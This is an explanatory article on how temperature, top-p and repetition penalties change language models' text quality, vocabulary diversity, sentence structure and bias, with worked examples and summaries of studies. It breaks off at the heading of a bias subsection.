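Some of the best evidence on how the penalty affects quality comes from the era of base models. In *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021) had GPT-3 continue news articles from their first sentence. They varied the temperature from 0 to 1 and top-p from 0.4 to 0.96, and tested every setting with frequency penalties of 0 and 1. Ten trained annotators marked every error they found in each paragraph, using categories such as redundancy, self-contradiction and drifting off the subject. The study measured the share of the text that was marked as an error.

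Without a penalty, the less random settings produced more redundancy and the more random ones strayed further from the prompt. Greedy decoding did worst, worse even than GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model, at ordinary settings. The penalty lowered the error rate at every temperature and every value of top-p. With it, the least random settings had the fewest errors instead of the most, and greedy decoding had the lowest error rate of the fourteen combinations, matching articles by human journalists.

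The reversal probably happened because the penalty reduced the repetition in greedy text while keeping its main strength, the absence of unlikely tokens.

The tie with human writers is misleading, because annotators who are looking for mistakes will mark some in good prose too. Dou and colleagues rechecked a sample of the marked errors by hand and judged 48% of those in the best GPT-3 text to be real, against 9% of those in the human articles.

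Three features of the design also favour the penalty. The paragraphs were only 80 to 145 tokens long, so counts had little time to build up. The comparison of settings left out the mildest grammar errors, which would often include missing commas or articles. The researchers also discarded and regenerated any paragraph with no sentence ending between its 80th and 145th token, which would have excluded any text in which the penalty had suppressed the full stops. A penalty of 1 helped a base model write one good paragraph, but the study didn't test longer text or any penalty between 0 and 1.

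### Long texts and newer remedies

Ginart, Kodali and colleagues (2025), in *Lempel-Ziv Penalty*, tested penalties on much longer texts. They gave two open reasoning models hard science questions and competition maths, with a limit of 24,000 tokens. Reasoning models are tuned models that write out long workings before they answer, and they still loop at low temperatures.

Frequency penalty failed badly here, even at low values. At a penalty of 0.3 and T = 0, one model repeated a single token until the accumulated penalty made another token more likely, then repeated that one, and so on through the vocabulary. Ginart and colleagues attribute this to length, because over thousands of tokens the penalty effectively bans common words and the text becomes incoherent. The repetition penalty, which doesn't grow with the count, did better but still left loops in up to about 4% of answers at low temperatures.

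Their alternative, the Lempel-Ziv penalty, borrows from file compression. Programs that make zip files save space by replacing a repeated stretch of text with a pointer to its earlier occurrence. The penalty scores each possible next token by how much it would add to the compressed length of the text. A token that would continue a long repetition adds almost nothing, so the penalty favors tokens that would break the pattern. It covers only the last 512 tokens.

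The adjustment also has a limit. For a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, it ranges from about −1 for a token that extends a long repeated phrase to +17 for one that isn't in the window. Ginart and colleagues multiply it by 0.15, so the largest possible gap between two tokens is 2.7 logits, or a factor of 15 in the odds at T = 1. A frequency penalty of 0.3 reaches that size after nine uses of a token and keeps growing. With the new penalty, loops almost disappeared at every temperature, with no major loss of accuracy. The tests covered only exam questions, so they don't show whether the method makes prose more varied or more pleasant to read.

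Ginart and colleagues note that better training has largely removed the need for a repetition penalty in the leading chat models, even under greedy decoding, although they document a loop in Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model of the time, inside a coding tool. For someone drafting a letter with such a model, the main benefit that Dou and colleagues measured in GPT-3 has mostly gone, but the harm to articles, commas and names remains. If the aim is only to guard against a rare loop, software can do that without changing the scores. vLLM now has an option that ends the text early if a sequence of tokens repeats a set number of times, and the builders of the byte-level model chose a similar cut-off.

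## What the settings do to vocabulary

A higher temperature makes rarer words more likely, and a frequency penalty discourages repeats, so both should widen a text's vocabulary. The measured effects vary widely. ChatGPT's vocabulary scores barely changed across all the temperatures at which it wrote proper English, while a small open model's score rose 24-fold between T = 0.5 and T = 1.1. The models differ, but the scores are also inflated because they count misspelled words as new ones.

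### Counting different words

Here is a text of twenty words:

> The nurse hung up her coat and made tea. The tea was hot. The nurse drank the tea and smiled.

It has 20 words but only 13 different ones, because "the" occurs four times, "tea" three times, and "nurse" and "and" twice each. Linguists call each different word a type and each word of running text a token, so the type-token ratio is 13 divided by 20, or 0.65. Tokens here are whole words, not the word pieces that language models use.

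The ratio falls sharply as a text gets longer, because the writer has to reuse words. The first ten words of the example include nine different ones, a ratio of 0.90, and the ratio drops after that even though the style doesn't change. Martínez and colleagues pooled 126 ChatGPT essays into one text of 52,778 words, of which 4,551 were different, a ratio of only 0.09. *Back to basics in measuring lexical diversity* (2024) points out that this makes it hard to compare texts of different lengths.

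An old correction divides the number of different words by the square root of the text's length instead. The result, called the root type-token ratio or Guiraud's index, is 2.9 for the example and 19.8 for the pooled essays, so it overcorrects and favours long texts. The guidance for TAALED, a measuring tool distributed through PyPI, advises against both ratios and recommends MATTR and MTLD.

MATTR, the moving-average type-token ratio, is the average of the ratios in a window that slides along the text one word at a time. With a window of ten words, the example has eleven windows. The first has nine different words, the ninth has only six, and the average ratio is 0.80. Researchers usually use windows of 50 or 100 words. Since every window has the same length, a long text doesn't score lower just because it is long.

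MTLD, the measure of textual lexical diversity, counts how many words it takes for the ratio to fall to 0.72. *Reviews Matter* (2018), which scored 28 million chapters of fan fiction this way, describes the procedure. In the example, the ratio first falls below 0.72 at the seventeenth word, the "the" before the last "tea", where it is 12/17, or 0.71. That completes one segment, and the count starts again. The last three words contain no repeats, so they add nothing. Any repeats would have made them count as a fraction of a segment. The score is the number of words divided by the number of segments, here 20 divided by 1. The usual version also counts from the last word to the first and averages the two scores. In this case, the second score is also 20.

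An MTLD of 20 is very low, but the example is far too short for the score to be reliable. *PSI-Bench* (2026), which applies the measure to simulated patients, leaves out conversations with fewer than 100 words from the patient because the score is unstable below that length.

Unlike the other scores, Advanced Guiraud takes into account how common each word is in the language. Daller, Van Hout and Treffers-Daller proposed it in *Lexical Richness in the Spontaneous Speech of Bilinguals*. It is the number of different words that are not on a list of common words, divided by the square root of the text's length in words. If the list includes every word in the example, the score is 0. Changing "coat" to "cardigan" and "drank" to "sipped", when neither new word is on the list, raises it to 2/√20, or 0.45. The other scores stay the same, because each new word occurs once, as did the word it replaced.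 Rare words therefore raise Advanced Guiraud whether or not the rest of the text is repetitive.

### Why misspelled words raise the scores

Now suppose that the last sentence of the original comes out as "Teh nusre drank hte taea and smiled." The software compares spellings, so four repeated words have turned into four new ones:

| | Original | With "cardigan" and "sipped" | With four misspellings |
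|---|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Root type-token ratio | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| MATTR, ten-word window | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| MTLD | 20 | 20 | 37 |
| Advanced Guiraud | 0 | 0.45 | 0.89 |

The misspelled version gets the highest score on every measure. Even Advanced Guiraud counts invented words as advanced, because they are never on a list of common words. *Measuring Lexical Diversity in Texts* notes that researchers can define a type by its spelling, dictionary form or word family. Grouping related forms makes "drink" and "drank" one type, but it doesn't help with "taea", which has no dictionary form or word family.

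MTLD is the most sensitive measure. The misspelled text repeats too few words for the ratio to fall to 0.72, so the formula treats all twenty words as an unfinished segment. The fraction completed is (1 − 0.85)/(1 − 0.72), or 0.54, and dividing 20 by 0.54 gives an MTLD of 37, which is more than the number of words in the text. The type-token ratio and MATTR cannot exceed 1, but MTLD rises steeply as repeats disappear. A 400-word text with only five repeats would score about 9,000.

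### Four settings on ChatGPT

Martínez and colleagues published the broadest early test in 2024, on models that OpenAI has long since replaced. They tested GPT-3.5 on 501 prompts, which were essay topics from an English exam and the New York Times, and questions about medicine, finance, computing and other subjects. GPT-4 got only the 175 New York Times topics. They scored each text on MATTR and MTLD, and pooled the texts by category to score them on two other measures.

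| Setting | Range tested | Range with usable text | Effect within the usable range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1.2 | Slight rise |
| Frequency penalty | −2 to 2 | 0 to 0.5 | Slight rise |
| Presence penalty | −2 to 2 | All of it | Rise in roughly a straight line |
| Top-p | 0 to 1 | All of it | None, apart from a small rise close to 1 |

Martínez and colleagues excluded temperatures of 1.4 and above, and frequency penalties of 1.0 and above or −0.5 and below, because those settings produced too many invalid words. This exclusion largely determined the result, since MATTR and MTLD both rose sharply toward the high end of each setting. The rise came mostly from strings such as "fulfilievedg" and "ballo", which appear in one of the paper's garbled samples, so a chart of the full range overstates how much temperature and frequency penalty enrich vocabulary.

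Another sample runs words together, as in "itisdiretenely". A high frequency penalty could cause this. Many models have separate tokens for "is" with and without a space in front, so when the penalty has lowered the probability of the first, the second can become the more likely of the two. A scoring program then counts the whole run as a single new word.

A frequency penalty of 1 ruined these essays, but in the test by Dou and colleagues it improved GPT-3's news paragraphs, which were much shorter. The exam essays averaged about 420 words at the default settings, so the penalty had far more text over which to build up.

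The two penalties are probably more alike than they look in the table. A frequency penalty lowers a used word's score by at least as much as a presence penalty of the same size, but it had only one usable step, from 0 to 0.5. The presence penalty, which doesn't grow with each use, had eight usable steps, from −2 to 2. It is the better tool for widening such a model's vocabulary mainly because it can be raised further.

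Martínez and colleagues also assigned the model roles, such as a five-year-old child, an affluent woman or a scholar with a rich vocabulary. The child's vocabulary was narrower on all four measures. The scholar scored higher on the two pooled measures but barely higher on MATTR and MTLD. This may be because, as in the cardigan example, replacing a common word with a rare one doesn't change the amount of repetition within an essay, but when different essays use different rare words, the pooled text contains more distinct words.

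### A small base model

A base model reacts far more strongly. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida, 2025) examines whether sampling settings can fool programs that detect machine-written text, and also measures vocabulary. The study used 2,000 English texts written by people in 11 fields, each with a matching prompt. Llama-3.2-3B, a base model with 3 billion parameters, answered every prompt at 37 settings, writing up to 512 tokens each time. The texts by people had an MTLD of 94.6.

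| Temperature | MTLD | Repetition penalty | MTLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 28 | 1.05 | 428 |
| 0.7 | 39 | 1.10 | 1,600 |
| 0.9 | 70 | 1.15 | 3,020 |
| 1.0 | 121 | 1.20 | 4,374 |
| 1.1 | 685 | 1.25 | 5,098 |
| 1.2 | 7,081 | 1.30 | 5,571 |
| 1.3 | 15,265 | | |

At the low end of the temperature scale, the model repeats itself. In the sample that Dubois and colleagues print for T = 0.5, it writes an abstract for a research paper, copies out the prompt and then writes the same abstract again. At T = 0.9 it produces an abstract that could pass for a real one. At T = 1.2 the text starts as an abstract but degenerates into fragments of code and invented words.

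From T = 1.1 upward, the scores exceed the length of the texts (about 400 tokens on average), so they no longer describe a stretch of words in any one text. Perplexity, which reflects how surprising a text is to a language model, also shows how abruptly the text breaks down. It was 14 for the texts by people, 38 at T = 1.0 and 612 at T = 1.1.

Even at T = 1.0, some of the model's MTLD score comes from bad tokens. Top-p sampling at 0.95, which excludes the least likely words, lowered the score by nearly a third, from 121 to 84, and left the model's vocabulary slightly less varied than people's.

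Dubois and colleagues point out that a repetition penalty of only 1.05 produced more than four times the score of the human texts. A fairer comparison is with the same model at T = 1.0 and no penalty, which puts the increase at about 3.5-fold, still very large. The model was apparently sampling without truncation, so whenever the penalty made used words less likely, some of their probability went to good alternatives and some to tens of thousands of bad ones. The printed sample is mostly grammatical, but it twice mentions a "constraintigraph", which doesn't exist.

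When Dubois and colleagues added a repetition penalty of 1.05, Simpson's index, the chance that two words drawn at random from the text are the same, fell by almost half. This contradicts their description of the text at this setting as repetitive. The result may not carry over to other models, because Hollows showed that the same penalty can be stronger or weaker depending on the model.

### Larger models in English and Czech

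Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *AI Brown and AI Koditex*, compared temperatures on much larger models, from the GPT-3 generation up to GPT-4.5. They took 500 English and 676 Czech texts from collections that linguists had built to cover many genres, gave each model the first 500 words of every text and had it write a continuation. Most models did this once at T = 0 and once at T = 1. The researchers then computed MATTR with a 100-word window.

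Vocabulary at T = 1 was at least as varied as at T = 0 for every model in both languages, except DeepSeek-V3 in Czech. Milička and colleagues don't explain the exception. There were about two dozen pairs to compare, and many of the differences were small, so one reversal could easily be chance. Variety also depended on the model, and several of Anthropic's Claude models came close to the human texts at both temperatures.

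MATTR was a sensible choice here because temperature also changed how much some models wrote. GPT-4's English continuations were a third longer in total at T = 0 than at T = 1. That extra length alone would have lowered a plain type-token ratio, making the vocabulary at T = 0 look poorer.

The corpora probably understate the effect of temperature, because only tuned models have texts at both temperatures. The two base models, davinci-002 and the untuned Llama 3.1, appear only at T = 1. Davinci-002 tended to repeat sentences endlessly at T = 0, and a comparison that included those loops would have shown a much larger effect. The same three researchers analysed the style of texts like those in the corpora in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) and found no systematic difference between the two temperatures in either language, so whatever temperature added to the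 vocabulary was too little to change the overall stylistic profile.

Higher temperatures also widen vocabulary in story writing. When tuned versions of Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Gemma, Falcon and OLMo, all with roughly 7 billion parameters, continue a story at a higher temperature, they use a wider vocabulary and their stories become only slightly less relevant to the opening. The models' ranking by vocabulary size stays much the same across temperatures. Asking for as much creativity as possible makes almost no difference. Tuning itself tends to widen vocabulary, since the tuned versions score higher than their base models.

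Temperature has a much larger effect on how much vocabulary separate answers share. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) reports how much vocabulary varies among a model's answers to the same request, for eight kinds of task. Gemini 2.5 Flash's diversity scores ranged from 0.07 to 0.35 at T = 0 and from 0.38 to 0.76 at T = 1. Much of that increase is inevitable, because a model at T = 0 gives nearly the same answer every time. Once the answers vary, raising the temperature further adds little diversity. GPT-4o's scores rose by only 0.03 to 0.06 from T = 1 to T = 2.

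### Why the effects differ in size

Broken text accounts for the largest increases. Excluding temperatures of 1.1 and above reduces the rise that Dubois and colleagues measured from several hundredfold to about fourfold.

A fourfold rise is still much larger than the slight rise in ChatGPT, even though both studies used MTLD and their usable temperature ranges overlap. The most likely reason is that Llama-3.2-3B is a base model and ChatGPT is tuned. At T = 0.5 the base model loops, which pushes its score far below the human level, and at T = 1 without truncation it draws enough odd words to push the score above that level. A tuned model seldom loops and concentrates its probability on fewer words, so low and high temperatures both affect its score less. But Llama-3.2-3B is also very small, and the two studies used different prompts and different versions of the score, so neither can separate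 the effect of tuning from the effect of size.

The size of the increase also depends on the measure. In the worked example, four misspellings raised MATTR by 15% and MTLD by almost 90%. The same change in a text can look modest in the AI Brown corpus, which uses MATTR, and dramatic in the detection study, which uses MTLD. Reports that give only a percentage increase in "lexical diversity" are therefore hard to interpret, especially if they don't say how many of the words were real.

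Testing a narrow range of settings can also hide an effect. Milička and colleagues compared only T = 0 and T = 1 for most models, so they could not have seen a rise that begins above 1. Martínez and colleagues had only two usable values of the frequency penalty, 0 and 0.5. They found a slight rise between the two on two old models, but we can't tell from this whether 0.7 would have produced a larger rise before the text broke down.

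### Whether a higher score means a better vocabulary

A higher MTLD score is an improvement when the low score came from the model repeating itself. When the temperature was raised from 0.5 to 0.9, the base model's MTLD rose from 28 to 70, and its sample went from a duplicated abstract to a plausible one. Dubois and colleagues treat the human score as the target and judge text that scores above or below it to be worse, which fits their samples better than assuming a higher score is always better.

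Many tuned models may already use a more diverse vocabulary than people do. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis, 2025) compared essays by 240 people and four versions of ChatGPT on whether it is better to know many subjects or to specialise in one. Each version wrote thirty essays at its default temperature. ChatGPT scored as more diverse than people on all six measures of vocabulary, which included MATTR, how evenly a text uses its different words, and how far apart it repeats them. The two newest versions, o4-mini and GPT-4.5, differed most from the human writers. For models like these, a setting that raises diversity further makes the text less like a person's.

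This doesn't quite agree with Milička and colleagues, who found some models close to the human level. The difference may come partly from the human comparison texts, because the human level of vocabulary depends on who is writing and what they are writing about. One study used extracts from published British writing, and the other used short essays by people recruited online, half of whom had English as a second language.

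Kendro and colleagues also found no significant difference in vocabulary between people with only a high school education and people with doctorates, or between native and non-native writers. With thirty people in each group, the test could have missed small differences. Still, if people with years more education don't score measurably higher, a few extra points are weak evidence that one text is better written than another.

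Good writing often needs repetition. In the twenty-word example, a writer could replace the second "nurse" with "caregiver" and the last "tea" with "beverage". This would raise every score in the table except Advanced Guiraud, which would also rise if the new words were not on the list. But the text would be worse, because a reader might wonder whether the caregiver was a second person. The problem is more serious in contracts and instructions, where a reader may take a new term to mean a new thing.

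*Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) gave three open models a word association test, in which people normally respond to a cue with the first words that come to mind. Raising the temperature made the models' responses more varied but generally less typical of the responses people give.

Raising the temperature does not remove what is distinctive about a model's vocabulary. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) describes a program that identifies machine-written text from 14 features of style, and tests it on texts that Llama-3.1-8B wrote for the same 1,000 prompts at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0. The program became only modestly less accurate as the temperature rose, and lexical diversity was the most informative feature at all three settings.

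## What the settings do to sentence structure

A text can have a rich vocabulary and still use the same structure in every sentence. *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (Guo, Shang and Clavel, 2024) scored the output of six models for variety in vocabulary and in sentence structure, and found a correlation of only 0.13 between the two. In tuned models, a higher temperature widens the vocabulary somewhat but leaves sentence structure mostly unchanged, at least up to T = 1. Base models change far more, because at low temperatures they repeat whole sentences. No study seems to have isolated the effect of a frequency penalty on sentence structure, so it has to be inferred mainly from how the penalty works.

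### Complexity and variety

Complexity is how long or deeply nested the sentences are, and variety is how many different patterns they follow. Simple sentences can all follow the same pattern, as in "The nurse hung up her coat. The doctor put down his bag. The porter picked up the post." The sentences in a contract may be very complex and also follow one pattern, each opening with a long condition and ending with a duty.

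Researchers can measure the structure of a sentence such as "The nurse hung up her coat because the room was warm, and she made tea" in several ways.

The mean length of T-unit measures complexity. A T-unit is a main clause plus any clauses that depend on it. "The nurse hung up her coat because the room was warm" is one T-unit of 11 words, and "and she made tea" is another of 4, so the mean is 7.5, while the sentence they form has 15 words. A child who joins ten short statements with "and" writes a very long sentence made of short T-units.

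Part-of-speech sequences measure variety in sentence structure. Software replaces each word with its grammatical type, so the example begins determiner, noun, verb, particle, pronoun, noun. A second sentence, "A dog dug up my lawn while the gate was open, but it left footprints," has a different subject and mostly different words but the same sequence of types. Without punctuation, each sentence contains 13 runs of three types, all distinct. The second sentence adds no new runs, so the share of distinct runs falls from 100% to 50%.

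A dependency tree shows which word each word in a sentence depends on. In the example, "hung" is at the top. "Nurse" and "coat" attach to it as subject and object, "her" attaches to "coat", and the "because" clause attaches to "hung" as a separate branch. Guo and colleagues label every word in the tree with its part of speech, calculate the distance between two trees based on the pieces they share, and average this distance over all pairs of sentences. The comparison ignores word order, so moving "because the room was warm" to the front changes the part-of-speech sequence but leaves the tree the same except for an extra comma.

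### Few candidate words, few patterns

An early study of GPT-2 found that the model needed a wider choice of tokens to vary its sentence structure than to vary its vocabulary. See, Pappu and colleagues (2019), in *Do Massively Pretrained Language Models Make Better Storytellers?*, used the smallest GPT-2 (117 million parameters), further trained on stories from Reddit. They kept the temperature at 1 and varied k, the number of candidate tokens that top-k sampling allows, from 1 to the whole vocabulary of about 50,000. At each value, the model wrote 1,000 stories of 150 words.

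With few candidates, sentences were shorter than people's and followed fewer patterns. They had more verbs and pronouns, and fewer nouns and adjectives. One story at k = 2 opens with a man of the people who then calls himself a strong man twice in the same words. As k rose, both kinds of variety climbed to the human level, but words got there well before patterns:

| Length of run | k at which word variety matched people's | k at which part-of-speech variety matched people's |
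|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| 2 | 800 | 9,000 |
| 3 | 600 | 6,000 |

At k = 600, the stories repeated three-word phrases no more often than people do, but they still reused grammatical patterns more often. A likely reason is that most candidates for a given position are the same grammatical type. After "the nurse hung up her", nearly all the plausible tokens are nouns, so a less common choice changes "coat" to "cardigan" but keeps the sentence pattern. If this explanation is right, temperature should also change words more readily than structures.

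Matching the human level of variety did not make the stories good. See and colleagues include a story generated at k = 1,000 that is grammatical but makes no sense, in which a dog is hired to drive a car through a lawn.

### Base models at different temperatures

The clearest evidence on the effect of temperature itself in base models comes from *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages* (2024). Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima generated text with Pythia, a base model of 160 million parameters, converted it to part-of-speech tags, and examined how much a proper noun at one point in the text affects the odds of another one further on.

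At T = 0.4, the link between two positions in the text never faded with distance, because the model was repeating itself in a loop. At T = 1 it faded slowly, much as it does in human writing, and at T = 1.6 it faded quickly because the text was disordered. Larger models gave similar results. The text changed from repetitive to disordered at about T = 1, close to the temperature at which the model best matched a sample of real text.

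Nakaishi and colleagues conclude that natural language is at a critical point, like a magnet at the temperature where it loses its magnetism. This is open to doubt, because *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages* (2026) describes artificial languages whose correlations fade in the same slow way but which have no apparent critical temperature. The base model's shift from repetition to disorder doesn't depend on whether their conclusion is right.

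### Multidimensional analysis in English and Czech

The stylistic benchmark by Milička, Marklová and Cvrček covers larger and mostly tuned models. They found no systematic difference between T = 0 and T = 1 in English or Czech. They used multidimensional analysis, which the linguist Douglas Biber developed in the 1980s. The method starts by counting dozens of features, such as past-tense verbs, pronouns and types of clause, in a large collection of texts. Some features rise and fall together. Fiction, for example, has many past-tense verbs and many third-person pronouns, while contracts have few of either. A statistical procedure finds these groups of features and turns each one into a scale, called a dimension. Linguists name the dimension after what the texts at each end have in common. Past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns belong to a dimension that runs from narrative to non-narrative.

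*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* compared each model's continuation of a human text with the actual continuation, using six dimensions derived from 67 features for English and eight derived from 137 for Czech. On each dimension, it judged the difference against how much the human texts naturally vary between their two parts.

In English, a model's style profiles at T = 0 and T = 1 were often each other's nearest neighbours, which suggests that temperature had little effect on style. DeepSeek-V3's two profiles were paired this way, as were Gemini 2.0 Flash's.

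But the finding rests on which profiles grouped together, and the groups were not clear-cut. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo resembled each other at T = 1, but their T = 0 versions belonged to other groups. In Czech, texts generated at the same temperature often grouped together, as they would if temperature had an effect.

One large exception was GPT-3.5 Turbo in completion mode, which continues a text without the chat format. In English, it came very close to human style at T = 1 but ranked second to last at T = 0. Milička and colleagues saw it loop at T = 0 in Czech, and looping may also explain the English result. As with vocabulary, the comparison left out models that looped at T = 0, and temperature probably affected those models most.

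The profiles are also averages. They could be the same for a model that wrote equally narrative stories at one temperature and a mixture of very narrative and hardly narrative ones at another. The benchmark is good evidence that temperature between 0 and 1 doesn't push a tuned model's typical style in any consistent direction, but it provides little evidence about variety.

### Templates that survive sampling

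Two other studies measured structural variety directly. In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) looked for templates, which are part-of-speech sequences that recur across a collection of texts. "A romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" have the same template, though the only word they share is "a". When OLMo-7B, a small tuned model, summarised reviews of 500 films, the template of "creates a unique and intense viewing" appeared 103 times.

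Researchers varied temperature and top-p separately and counted the texts that contained at least one six-word template. In the open-ended task, the model received only the start-of-text marker and continued from there.

| Setting | Film summaries with a template | Open-ended texts with a template |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 97.0% | 100% |
| T = 0.8 | 96.6% | 71.8% |
| T = 0.85 | 96.6% | 74.0% |
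| T = 0.9 | 97.4% | 73.4% |
| T = 0.95 | 97.2% | 75.4% |
| Top-p from 0.8 to 0.95 | 95.8% to 97.8% | 71.0% to 77.2% |

Sampling did not reduce templates in the summaries. The open-ended texts dropped from 100% because sampling made them differ from one another, whereas greedy decoding from the same opening marker produces the same text every time. Once the texts differed, the exact setting hardly mattered, but the tested temperatures were close together and none was above 1.

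A share of 97% leaves little room to show a change, so Shaib and colleagues also measured the compression ratio of the part-of-speech tags, which is higher when the tags are more repetitive. For the film summaries, the ratio was 6.45 under greedy decoding and 6.14 at T = 0.95, compared with 5.31 for summaries written by people. Raising the temperature therefore closed about a quarter of the gap between the model's summaries and the human ones.

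Only 46.4% of the human summaries contained a template, less than half of OLMo's share. Much of that difference may come from length, because a longer text has more chances to contain one. OLMo produced 0.041 templates per word and people produced 0.040. Other models produced clearly more templates per word than people did, with Llama-3-70B at 0.151.

Sampling doesn't remove the templates, partly because the model learns them from common patterns in its training text. Three-quarters of OLMo's templates were among the common patterns in a sample of its original training text, compared with a third of other sequences, and the model had learned them by the first saved stage of that training. Thousands of different words can fit a pattern that common, so a higher temperature can change every word and leave the pattern intact.

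### Trees and temperature

Guo and colleagues compared dependency trees in stories by the six small tuned models whose vocabulary widened at higher temperatures. Human writing scored 65.4 for structural variety, and the models scored between 52.6 and 58.1. As the temperature rose, most models' scores moved up and down within a narrow range, but those of OLMo and Falcon fell. Both were trained on much less text than the others, but it isn't clear why that should make structures more alike at a higher temperature.

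A proper test of variety across texts would check whether ten stories for the same prompt share their structures. This test doesn't show that, because each story answered a different prompt.

Tuning had a more consistent effect than temperature. The tuned versions scored lower than their base models for structural variety, though they scored higher for variety of vocabulary. Guo and colleagues could follow OLMo through each stage of tuning. Its structural variety changed little during instruction training and dropped during preference training.

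In the same study, more than 99% of the models' trees resembled trees that people write, but many human trees resembled none of the models'. Llama's stories covered only 35% of the human trees, Gemma's 38% and OLMo's 39%, while Falcon's and Qwen's each covered 75%. The models lacked the pattern in human phrases like "the old woman down the street" and overused the one in phrases like "its feathers stained with blood".

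Falcon had the lowest variety score of the six but almost the best coverage, so one measure can't substitute for the other. The variety score averages over all pairs of sentences, so a rare structure barely changes it, whereas coverage falls with each human structure that a model never writes. A study that reports only the variety score can miss the loss of unusual sentences.

The gap between models and people in the variety of sentence structure also depends on the kind of writing. When the base versions of the six models continued Wikipedia articles, four produced text with more varied syntax trees than the human text.

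### Rare structures at T = 1

*Domain Regeneration* (Ju, Blix and Williams, 2025) is a much larger study of what happens to unusual sentences. Tuned Llama and Mistral models were given the first 256 words of Wikipedia articles, the first 180 words of news stories, or the title of a question from a forum for simple explanations, and they wrote the rest. The researchers then compared millions of sentences with the originals.

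Average sentence length hardly differed, at 24.9 words for Wikipedia and 23.2 for Llama-2-70B. But the models wrote fewer very short and very long sentences. Nearly all the measures of complexity also varied less in the models' texts. One of them, the Yngve score, rises when long phrases come before the part of the sentence they lead up to, as in "That the nurse had left so early surprised everyone." English seldom uses a whole clause as the subject like this. The models' texts had fewer sentences with high Yngve scores than the human texts, and their highest scores were lower. The range of nesting depth narrowed less, and in the forum answers it was about as wide as in people's.

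Average complexity changed differently from variety. For example, a model's encyclopedia article may have more complex sentences than a real one but fewer kinds of sentence. Llama's Wikipedia and news texts were mostly more complex than the originals, while its forum answers were about as complex or simpler. Ju and colleagues suggest that the models exaggerate what is typical of each kind of writing.

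The study used only T = 1, so it can't show how temperature affects rare structures. Because a temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, the loss of rare structures probably comes from the model rather than the temperature setting. Ju and colleagues expect a lower temperature to reduce variety further, but say it isn't clear whether a higher one would restore the rare structures. Most of the unlikely tokens that a higher temperature makes more probable would lead to errors rather than to rare structures such as clausal subjects.

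### What a frequency penalty can do to structure

A frequency penalty should affect sentence structure only indirectly, because it counts tokens, not patterns. The Lempel-Ziv penalty that Ginart and colleagues propose responds to repeated strings, but only if the tokens are the same, so it would also miss a sentence template reused with different words.

Penalizing the sentence patterns themselves would create another problem, since ordinary grammar constantly reuses a small set of them. The byte-level model in *One Byte, One Token*, which also has a tiny vocabulary, gives an idea of the scale. A ban on repeated byte sequences would have wrongly interfered at 41% of the steps in normal text.

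A high frequency penalty can affect sentence structure indirectly by suppressing common tokens such as full stops. This can lengthen sentences and so inflate complexity scores. For example, "The nurse hung up her coat. She made tea. The room was warm." averages 4.3 words per sentence. Without the first two full stops, a program would count one sentence of 13 words. The text's score on the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which estimates the school grade a reader needs from the length of words and sentences, would then rise by more than three grades, although the words are the same. Software that draws dependency trees may also attach the second and third statements to the first, which makes the tree deeper.

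This error should not affect the mean length of T-unit when a person marks the clauses, because the text has three main clauses however it is punctuated. A program that first splits the text at full stops can still get the T-units wrong.

A frequency penalty can make sentences simpler because it suppresses common words such as "and", "because", "that" and "which", which are needed to join or nest many clauses. *In-Place Instruction Following in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested the penalty on models that fill in the words of a text over several passes instead of strictly from left to right. A moderate penalty worked best, and performance fell at 0.7 and above. The paper attributes the fall to the penalty suppressing connecting words, as well as phrases that the task required. It measured task performance but not sentence structure.

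In a model that loops, a penalty may at first lower the complexity score. See and colleagues found that GPT-2's average sentence length fell as they allowed fewer candidate tokens, but rose sharply at k = 1 (greedy decoding). At that setting, the model produced long repeating passages with no full stop, and the program counted each as one sentence. A small penalty would probably break such loops and lower the average, and a larger one would then raise it again by suppressing full stops.

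## What the settings do to bias

A higher temperature should make a model choose people more evenly and use more negative language. In early base models, negative language clearly increased. In the tuned models tested more recently, most measured effects are small or differ from model to model, partly because averages hide them. Frequency penalty instead lowers the scores of the pronouns and group names that a text repeats.

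### Opposite effects on skew and slurs

Suppose a model is about to write the first pronoun for an engineer and prefers "he" to "she" by 70 to 30. Later in the story, a slur is 500 times less likely than the most likely word. Raising both odds to the power 1/T gives:

| Temperature | "He" to "she" | Most likely word to slur |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 100:0 | The slur never appears |
| 0.5 | 84:16 | 250,000:1 |
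| 1 | 70:30 | 500:1 |
| 1.5 | 64:36 | 63:1 |
| 2 | 60:40 | 22:1 |

Lowering the temperature produces more male engineers and fewer slurs, and raising it does the reverse, so no temperature is best for both. Raising the temperature can't produce more women than men here, because it only moves the odds towards even.

Under the softmax formula, a small rise in temperature makes a token more likely if its logit is below the average logit and less likely if it is above. This average weights each logit by its token's current probability.

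Slurs usually have a probability well below the average, but a stereotype can be the most likely continuation. In a story about a female manager, the model might give "bossy" a probability of 40%, "firm" 35% and "calm" 25%. "Bossy" rises to 46% at T = 0.5 and to 100% under greedy decoding, and falls to 37% at T = 2. In such cases, a low temperature increases both group skew and loaded language.

Truncation can make skew worse. If a model writing about an engineer gives "he" a probability of 92% and "she" 8%, top-p sampling with p = 0.9 keeps only "he", so the engineer is never called "she".

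### More negative text and smaller gaps

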